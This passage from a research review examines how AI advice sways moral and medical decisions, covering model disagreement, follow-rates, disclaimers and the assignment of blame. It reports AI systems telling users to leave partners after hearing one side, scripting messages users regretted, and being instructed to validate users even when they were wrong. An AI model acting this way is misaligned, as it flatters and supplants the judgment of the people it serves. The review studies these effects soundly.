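Rosbach and colleagues also gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The rate stayed at 7%, but the errors were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each average covers only 19 estimates, so the result only tentatively suggests that time pressure would make a busy physician's errors larger.

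### The lack of an answer key for moral advice

No later test will show whether stopping Mrs. Dahl's ventilator was right, so researchers might use the majority view of a panel as the standard instead. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and compared three language models' answers with the majority answer of five physicians. The models matched the majority in 22, 26 and 27 cases, not much better than chance. The researchers then revised the prompts until agreement stopped improving, at 38 to 40 cases. They used the same cases for the revisions and the final count, so the models might agree less with the panel on new cases.

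In one case, a nine-year-old girl needs non-emergency surgery on a broken elbow, and only her teacher is with her. The first answer from Gemini, one of the models, was that the surgeon could proceed. Its answer changed after another model rewrote the question to be about whether the surgeon had the necessary consent. The new answer is surely better, because non-emergency surgery on a child normally requires a parent's consent. But the rewritten question also revealed the problem Gemini had missed.

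Over-reliance on moral advice can be measured in cases with a settled legal or professional rule. A surgeon who operated because of Gemini's first answer, for example, would be over-relying on it. In other cases, the panel's majority view is a poor standard for the right answer. The panel's members came from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, and none was an ethicist. If three of them would stop Mrs. Dahl's ventilator and two would wait, a physician who waits has not made a mistake. Scoring her against the majority would mark her wrong for a defensible view, and would count it as a success if an AI system talked her out of it.

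### Different models, different recommendations

Researchers can check whether AI systems agree with each other even without an answer key. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, presented 60 invented dilemmas three times each to five models. For each dilemma, the models had to answer yes or no on whether to take a proposed action.

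| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Cases with the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 51 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 59 of 59 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 57 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 54 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 60 of 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one case, which leaves 59 for comparing all five models. On average, two models gave the same answer 79.0% of the time. Models that often say no will sometimes agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. At least one model disagreed with the others in 27 of the 59 cases.

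Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model whose share of "yes" answers was the only one to differ significantly from the others'. It was the lone dissenter in 13 of the 27 cases where the models disagreed. In the other 14, about a quarter of all cases, the four larger models disagreed among themselves.

A physician who consults only one model would not learn of this disagreement. Repeating the question might not reveal it either, since Llama-3-8B gave the same answer every time and was still the outlier. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly high, with medians from 0.75 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

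The practical effect depends on how strongly the advice influences physicians. Suppose two hospitals see the same 100 cases but buy different models, which disagree in 21 of them. If the advice effect is 45 percentage points, as in the first invented ward, about nine patients would be treated differently because the hospitals bought different models.

The real disagreement could be smaller or larger than measured. The dilemmas had a median length of only 18 words, so the models may have disagreed partly because they filled in missing facts differently. A fuller description of Mrs. Dahl's case might bring them closer together. But models can also give the same yes-or-no answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven cases where all five answered no, and found material differences in two.

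The results show that a physician should not treat one model's recommendation as the settled view of medical ethics, or even assume that another AI system would have told her the same thing. The disagreement doesn't show that any of the recommendations were wrong. Some were wrong if the dilemma has only one right answer, but both options may be defensible.

### What researchers can measure without a right answer

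Researchers can measure the effect of advice on a moral decision without knowing which answer is correct. They could choose dilemmas on which two models disagree and randomly assign each physician to see one model's recommendation. Both recommendations would be genuine, so the researchers would not have to invent an argument for either side. The result would show how much the advice influenced trained professionals, which the experiments with members of the public cannot establish.

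For judgments on a numerical scale, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between the advice and their first judgment:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose Mrs. Dahl's physician rates her inclination to withdraw ventilation at 40 out of 100, reads advice equivalent to 80, and ends at 60. The weight is the 20-point change divided by the 40-point gap between the first rating and the advice, or 0.5. In the tumor-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51 using a version of the measure that ignores the direction of the change, and more experienced participants relied on the AI less. They call the effect anchoring bias, but they also cite work suggesting that moving about halfway toward independent, well-meant advice can be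 reasonable. The weight therefore measures how much the advice influenced someone, without showing that the change was a mistake. It is also hard to calculate when the advice is simply "withdraw", because researchers have to decide what number that represents. If they scored it as 100, the same physician's weight would fall to 0.33.

Some mistakes in moral advice are factual, such as mixing up two patients' wishes. Researchers could plant such a mistake in a recommendation, give physicians the full chart, and count how many notice it.

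Researchers could also test whether physicians still respond to the patient's wishes after reading advice. Half of them would read that Mrs. Dahl never wanted machines to keep her alive, and the other half that she wanted every possible treatment. Both groups would see the same recommendation to withdraw treatment, while further groups would read the same two accounts without a recommendation. If her wishes strongly affected the decisions of physicians who saw no recommendation but had little effect on those who saw one, the advice would have displaced a reason that nearly everyone agrees should count.

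## What people do with AI advice outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments on moral advice couldn't show whether anyone later acted on it. In a UK trial, people reported weeks later what they had done with an AI's advice. A study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude examined conversations that people had started for their own reasons.

### How many people ask AI for personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, put regular users of language models at up to 10% of the world's population. They estimate from consumer surveys and usage data that up to 20% of these users ask the models for personal advice. That would be as many as 160 million people, but the figure is rough because both percentages are upper limits and the sources don't all count the same thing. One source, a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, has a headline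 about nearly one in five Britons, not one in five users of AI. All the sources date from 2025 or earlier, and use has probably grown since.

None of this evidence measures moral advice separately from other personal advice. Asking how to sleep better and asking whether to cut off a brother who drinks are both requests for personal advice, but only the second is a moral question.

### Following advice two or three weeks later

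Luettgau and most of his co-authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Participants chose a topic, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions meant to lead them to a particular problem. A few questions were about moral matters, such as whether the person had hurt others in ways they might regret, but most were about problems such as tiredness, loneliness or a stalled career.

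The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute text conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight versions dealt with the person's problem and covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model received the person's background details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

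Of the participants who discussed a personal problem with the AI, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice that came up while chatting about a hobby.

Roughly six in ten people in the control group also reported following a chatbot's suggestions, about gardening or board games, so a good part of the headline 75.6% may reflect how readily people say yes to this question or how easy the advice was to follow. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers expected, and nobody checked what they had actually done.

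The difference between the groups is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22, but this isn't the share of people whose behavior the advice changed. The model gave advice much more often in the personal conversations, so people in those groups had more chances to follow at least some of it. The control group also received advice, on a different subject, so the comparison doesn't show what people with the same problem would have done after no advice or the opposite advice. As with the hospital follow rates, some of these people may already have planned to do what the advice recommended.

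Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to say they had followed it, which suggests that people weren't only reporting what they had meant to do anyway. But the researchers didn't assign surprising advice at random, and people may call advice surprising because it struck them as unusually good.

### Severe problems and high-stakes advice

Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues measured severity by combining each participant's own rating with a language model's rating of the conversation. Participants with problems of intermediate severity were the most likely to say they had followed the advice, and those with the most severe problems were the least likely.

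A severe problem doesn't necessarily lead to drastic advice. The AI might have suggested that someone with serious depression see a doctor, which they could safely have done. The researchers therefore also had a language model rate the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. This measure of stakes correlated only weakly (0.18) with the severity of the problem.

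People said they had followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely on AI less when the stakes are higher. However, a modest drop at high stakes would also fit the data well. The estimated relationship between stakes and following advice was slightly negative, and its 95% interval, from −0.17 to 0.01, only just included zero.

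The trial also can't show how often people follow bad advice, because a second model checked every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and found that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message. This is reassuring about GPT-4o's advice on everyday problems, but it doesn't show whether those 22 people would have noticed anything wrong.

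### Advice from a system that knows the user

Of the three choices the researchers varied, only the personal details made a clear difference. When the model had them, 77.7% of people reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% otherwise. The effect is small, but it comes from random assignment, unlike the results for surprise and severity. Luettgau and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots may remember dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations, so the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

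*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested repeated use directly. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, depended more on the repeated conversations than on personalization. However, everyone talked to a model every day, so the study measured the effect of repetition by comparing people with themselves over time, not with a group that didn't use one. The two kinds of personalization did lead to some differences in how receptive people were to advice.

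If familiarity matters this much, single-session experiments may understate the influence of a system that someone consults daily. Mrs. Dahl's physician, for example, would use the hospital's system repeatedly.

### How the Claude study rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations held between December 12 and 19, 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things (reality distortion), make value judgments that are not really their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion). Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for distortion, which for value judgments and actions depends largely on how much the user delegated to the AI. They called distortion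 "actualized" in the rarer cases where the conversation contained signs that it had happened.

The researchers also rated authority projection, in which users treat the AI as an authority over them. They expected it to make distortion more likely, though they did not count it as distortion by itself.

| Level | Value judgment distortion potential | Action distortion potential | Authority projection |
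|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out their own values | The AI helps the user clarify goals, or does technical or low-stakes tasks | The user treats the AI as a tool or a peer |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values | The user asks for input on minor decisions but keeps the final say | The user treats the AI as an expert on particular subjects |
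| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user regularly puts the AI's judgment above their own |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | The user submits to the AI completely |

The full instructions for rating value judgments add two rules that affect the results. A single answer can reach the moderate level if the AI is very confident and the stakes are high. If Mrs. Dahl's son asked Claude whether he was selfish to want another month, and it told him flatly that he was, that answer could be rated moderate. The scale also does not count conversations in which the AI merely agrees with a value judgment the user has already expressed. If the son wrote that his sister was heartless and Claude agreed, the conversation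 would score "none", although he might come away much surer of it.

The researchers used AI models to analyze the 1.5 million conversations, both to protect privacy and because reading them by hand would have taken too long. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these on each scale and described the behavior it found. The researchers grouped these descriptions into clusters and summarized them without revealing individual conversations.

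### How far to trust the ratings

To validate the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the scale has only four levels, so "within one" counts mild and moderate as a match, and the study's main rates depend on where that line falls. The screening step also discarded about 12% of the conversations that would have received a full rating of moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

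Small classification errors can also distort the rates for rare categories. If the system wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, and 50 validation conversations are far too few to detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not high-precision estimates.

Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic and were studying their employer's product, and Anthropic's models did the rating. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations. However, the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, so the authors are less likely to have softened them. They also published their instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots.

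### How often users hand over moral judgments

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for value judgment distortion and severe potential for action distortion were less common, each appearing in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations.

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% also includes conversations in which Claude only encouraged a false belief, so it does not measure the share of people who let Claude make their moral judgments.

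The summaries of value judgment distortion potential draw on 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe, about 0.5% of the sample, and those of action distortion potential draw on 13,172, about 0.9%. The 0.5% is the closest figure here to a count of moral advice, though it leaves out most people who ask one moral question and move on. It is a share of conversations rather than people. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the round number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, 0.5% would be about half a million conversations daily. Other companies' models and users may differ.

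### Why the study found no one with a distorted value judgment

Signs of actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. For value judgments, the researchers found none.

This is weak evidence that moral deference doesn't happen. The method counts a case only if the user shows some recognition of it in the same conversation, for instance by saying that they regret having listened. Someone who sends a disastrous message may well return an hour later to complain, but someone who has adopted a moral view from Claude has no similar reason to return, because the view now seems to be their own. By the time they regret it, they have usually stopped holding it, and they may never mention this to a chatbot. So the method could detect moral deference that the user had since given up, but would miss deference that lasted.

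The classifier was also largely untested. Sharma and colleagues adjusted their instructions for the other two kinds of actualized distortion using a handful of real examples, but could not find an example for value judgments. Yet they report user ratings for conversations with actualized value judgment distortion, drawn from the same user feedback they had searched for examples. The finished classifier may have flagged some of these conversations later, but it is unclear whether anyone checked them.

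### Asking for verdicts, permission and scripts

In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' value judgments, nearly all users had asked Claude to judge whether they were in the wrong, who was right, or whether a partner's behavior was manipulative. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them after hearing only one side of the story. Users rarely pushed back, and some seem to have ended relationships based on these judgments.

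Other users asked for permission. Some checked with Claude before eating or taking medicine, and according to one summary, people asked whether to shower or eat first. In the more extreme cases of authority projection, users addressed it as "Master". In a less extreme group of cases, one user wrote, "whatever decision you make I will execute". Hobbes would have said that this user had turned counsel into a command, though no hospital or employer had pressured them to.

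These phrases come from model-written summaries, which the researchers noticed did not always match the conversations. Authority projection was also uncommon. The researchers analyzed only 539 conversations that showed it to a moderate or severe degree. Some of those were misclassified, because the user had cast Claude as the servant, and others were role-play.

Action distortion most often involved scripts. Users trying to win over a romantic partner asked Claude what to say. Claude gave them the exact wording, sometimes with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending it, and they came back for the next message. Many appear to have sent Claude's words unchanged. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

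Such a user was free to rewrite or delete the message, and the recipient could fairly ask them to account for every word. Yet users who said "it wasn't me" didn't feel that the words were their own, even though they had the final say. Their regret doesn't prove that the message went against their values, since people also regret honest messages that go badly.

### What users thought of these conversations

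Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which people had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. People apparently liked receiving a verdict or a script, and disliked it only after they saw the result.

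People who click feedback buttons are not typical users, and a high rating may mean only that the answer was clear and useful. The researchers also couldn't compare the rating with how the same person would have rated a reply that left the question to them. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this feedback over the year, but that may reflect changes in who gives feedback. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will click to complain about them.

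High ratings could still shape what models do, because developers train models partly on human preferences. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the model to take over a judgment or decision. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had a preference model, which is trained to predict which reply people would favor, choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as the full set did on average. At least on those prompts, training a model on these preferences would have done little to increase or reduce how often it took over the user's judgment.

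## Tests of disclaimers, warnings and expressed uncertainty

Most people in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported following the AI's advice despite a notice to treat it with caution. But everyone saw the notice, so the trial can't show whether it made any difference. Testing that requires an experiment in which only some people, chosen at random, see a notice.

The wording also matters because different labels convey different information. "This comes from an AI" identifies the adviser, while "this may be wrong" means that the adviser makes mistakes. "The decision is yours", the note on the screen of Mrs. Dahl's physician, is about who has the right to choose, and would be true even if the adviser never made mistakes. "I'm not sure, but..." is part of the advice and expresses doubt about a particular answer.

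### Banners above a chat about a personal conflict

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to moral advice. Its 2,610 participants each talked to GPT-4o about a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout.

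The table gives each banner's effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small.

| Banner | Moral trust in the AI | Perceived objectivity of the AI | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Not significant | Not significant | −0.05 | +0.03 |
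| A warning that it may "validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the AI without reliably reducing its influence on them.

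That conclusion is better supported for repairing the relationship than for feeling in the right. With the strongest banner, the 95% interval for repair runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which rules out an improvement of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The interval for feeling in the right runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so a reduction large enough to matter is still possible. The estimate of −0.09 is close to the statistically significant −0.11 for objectivity, so the banners may have had a similar small effect on both.

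The simplest label had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues say recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI have focused on this label.

They offer several explanations for the weak effect of the explicit warnings. People felt just as understood and validated with a banner as without one, so the flattery may have worked through those feelings rather than through any judgment of the AI's reliability. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. If Mrs. Dahl's son asked a chatbot whether he was right to resist his sister, he could believe the banner and still become more confident that he was right.

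### Warnings that the advice may be wrong

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice in an online experiment with 400 participants, who answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. One change added a disclaimer that stayed on screen, another highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, and the third removed the direct answer. On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the most effective at improving appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and it didn't significantly slow people down. The other two changes reduced over-reliance, but participants took longer.

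*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes the same experiment less favorably. It emphasizes that the changes generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. This summarizes the banner experiment fairly but understates the result for the logic questions, where behavior did change. Disclaimers may suit logic questions unusually well because a person who decides to be careful can work through the argument again, while someone judging an estimate from an image can do little except look harder. Moral advice resembles both cases, since Mrs. Dahl's physician can check the facts in the chart but has no similar way to check the conclusion.

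A disclaimer can also direct people to someone else. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people each ask staged voice assistants four questions about medication. All the answers were potentially harmful, and half were followed by a disclaimer that the information "is not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

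This is a large difference for one sentence, though it concerns what people said they would do, and the disclaimer had just mentioned a doctor. In 54 of the 128 cases, people said they would simply do as the assistant suggested. The researchers report an effect on that choice only for another change, in which the assistant first repeated the question. People said they would follow the bad advice 33 times when the assistant repeated the question correctly and 21 times when it garbled the question. The statistical evidence for this difference was borderline, but a garbled question, unlike a standard disclaimer, is a sign that something has gone wrong with that particular answer.

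In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested whether making a disclaimer more prominent helps. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short passages about finance, medicine or AI with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. However, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw one at the top. The question therefore can't be measuring a disclaimer's influence, so the result is little evidence about the effect of placement.

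### Doubt expressed inside the advice

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt about individual answers. They asked 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four questions and wrong about four. For two groups, some of the engine's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

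| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with some general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Access to the AI had raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by about 6 points, or roughly a quarter.

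The gain in accuracy partly reflects how often the search engine was wrong. Within the first-person group, people did better on wrong answers that carried a hedge (52.0% correct, against 43.6% without one) and slightly worse on right answers that did (89.2%, against 92.2%). These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise. Taken at face value, they imply that randomly placed hedges help only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With a more accurate system, people would lose more by doubting its right answers than they would gain by doubting its mistakes. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would avoid this problem, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that how confident a model sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

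Hedges led some people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Among people without the AI, the figure was 93%. So the hedges restored only a little of the checking that people stopped doing when the AI gave them an answer.

The exact phrase can make a much larger difference when people have little else to go on. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

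| Introduction | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 responses, but a range from 4% to 100% is too wide to be chance. The results most likely differ from Kim and colleagues' 6 points because their hedge was followed by a fluent paragraph with links to sources. A recommendation about Mrs. Dahl would similarly have one line of doubt and a page of confident reasoning.

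Without a known correct answer, nobody can tell whether a system expressed the right amount of doubt about withdrawing the ventilator. A warning that a note in the chart may not refer to Mrs. Dahl would still be useful, because the physician could check.

### How often models still add disclaimers

Some language models now rarely include disclaimers when they answer medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for. They counted answers that explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of such answers fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

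The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But disclaimers also became less common within one company's models. On mental health questions, the category closest to personal advice, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer 80.7% of the time, GPT-4 43.7% and GPT-4.5 never.

For medical images, the same researchers report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers on chest X-rays and about a quarter of those on mammograms and skin. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is lower than in 2023 but far above the reported 1.05%.

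Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found a far higher rate in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers said that the patient should consult a professional. Much of the gap arises because Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou did not count advice to see a doctor. The queries also differed, since Reis and colleagues selected people with undiagnosed symptoms, who usually do need a doctor. Together, the two results suggest that models often tell people to see a doctor without mentioning their own limits.

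Differences in how studies define a disclaimer don't fully explain their differing results. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* counted explicit statements that the model could not give a diagnosis or formal medical advice, and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In the tests by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, later versions of GPT-4o rarely added a disclaimer to answers about any kind of image. The version, the wording of the question or the mention of a child may explain the difference. With somewhat newer models, including ChatGPT 5, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images.

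These counts cover only medical answers and exclude any standing notice that an app displays around the chat. How often models attach a disclaimer to moral advice is unknown.

### Why people may disregard a label

Participants told Bickmore and colleagues that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to test this, so a label may have less effect on a physician who has already seen it hundreds of times than their results suggest.

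Frequent disclaimers also don't show which answers to check. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* covered ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that were potentially harmful. Checking only the answers with disclaimers would have caught the potentially harmful ones about as often as checking at random.

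Some people take a disclaimer as a point in the adviser's favor. One of Todkar's respondents said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A participant in the voice-assistant experiment liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another thought the company was only trying to protect itself legally. People who read a disclaimer that way have no reason to doubt the advice because of it.

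Laboratory results for a single cue may not carry over to ordinary use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that experiments establish the effects of such cues under controlled conditions, while real conversations mix them. A single answer may contain a hedge, a citation and a confident conclusion.

### "The decision is yours"

No published experiment appears to have randomly added "advisory only" or "the decision is yours" to moral advice and measured whether people followed it less. Experiments on moral advice have instead varied its direction, source and reasons. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) had 121 people compare AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The advisers differed in whether their recommendations and their reasons matched the participant's values, and all argued confidently.

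The missing experiment would be simple to design but would need many people. Researchers would randomly assign opposite recommendations, as in the trolley experiments, and randomly add the label to half of them to test whether it shrinks the effect of the advice. Suppose that without the label, 90% of participants would withdraw Mrs. Dahl's ventilator when advised to withdraw it and 45% when advised to continue, and that with the label, those shares would be 85% and 50%. The label would then reduce the advice effect from 45 percentage points to 35. An experiment with one judgment per person would need about 2,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A study of 200 physicians could easily miss it.

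The label might work. A new resident may assume that the hospital expects her to follow a system it has paid for, and the label tells her that she may disagree. It could also remind an experienced physician of her duty to form her own view. Most participants in the voice-assistant experiment similarly took the disclaimer as a reminder not to follow the advice without question. But that disclaimer suggested asking a doctor, whereas "The decision is yours" doesn't suggest how the physician should go about deciding.

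An "advisory only" label could also increase an AI adviser's influence by making people more willing to consult it. When Park and colleagues asked people which of several AI advisers they would use for new tasks, they chose none 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. People seem more willing to involve an AI when they keep the final say, much as clinicians may be more willing to call an ethicist who assures them that physicians still decide. If the label raised the number of physicians in a hospital who open the system's recommendations from 40 to 60, and each was swayed as much as before, the system would change 50% more decisions, even though every recommendation stated that the decision was the physician's.

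## Who is blamed and who is liable after advice is followed

Judges have fined lawyers who relied on bad advice from AI tools. One attorney used such tools for court documents he submitted in October 2024, which contained false information. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine for him, not for the company behind the tools. But judges imposed these sanctions because the lawyers had broken a professional duty. Ordinary observers might divide the blame differently, and under some laws responsibility doesn't depend only on who formally decides.

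### How observers divide responsibility between the decider and the adviser

The lawyer's case comes from *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), which tested the question with real money. 51 people and GPT-4 wrote short pieces of advice. Then 60 other people, the deciders, either kept 100 points (worth £4) or kept 60 and gave 40 to a UN carbon-offset platform. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish, some read advice to be generous, and some read none.

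Finally, 633 US adults judged the deciders. They knew what each decider had chosen, which option the advice had favored and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decider, who lost three points for each one spent. They also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decider was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), with 50 meaning that both were equally responsible.

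| Decider's choice | Punishment, human adviser | Punishment, AI adviser | Responsibility score, human adviser | Responsibility score, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, as advised | 4.35 | 4.33 | 37.79 | 35.74 |
| Selfish, against the advice | 6.21 | 6.03 | 15.94 | about 17 |
| Generous, as advised | 1.71 | 1.74 | 37.50 | 34.95 |
| Generous, against the advice | 2.24 | 2.21 | 17.99 | about 18 |

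Deciders who had no advice drew 5.41 points of punishment for a selfish choice and 1.92 for a generous one. (The published mean for generous deciders who followed human advice is 1.17, but the regression implies 1.71, so two digits were probably swapped.)

When deciders followed advice, slightly more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI, by 2.05 points for selfish choices and 2.55 for generous ones. Both gaps are statistically significant but tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The source of the advice explained 0.2% and 0.4% of the variation left unexplained by other factors (partial eta squared). By comparison, whether the decider had followed the advice moved the score by about 20 points. Leib and colleagues call the responsibility results exploratory.

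Punishment did not differ by the source of the advice. For selfish choices made on selfish advice, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.34 to +0.30 points, which rules out all but a very small effect. Evaluators may have thought the gap in responsibility was too small to pay for. The scale also made them split responsibility between two parties, while the punishment task let them punish only the decider.

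Following selfish advice reduced a selfish decider's average penalty by about a fifth, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Selfish deciders lost on average about 65 pence without advice, 52 pence after following selfish advice and 73 pence after ignoring generous advice. Deciders still kept most of the responsibility, as the advisory label implies, although the evaluators saw no such label.

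Evaluators punished generous deciders about a third of a point more when the deciders had rejected selfish advice than when they had received no advice. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people dislike defiance even when the defiant person behaves well.

### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

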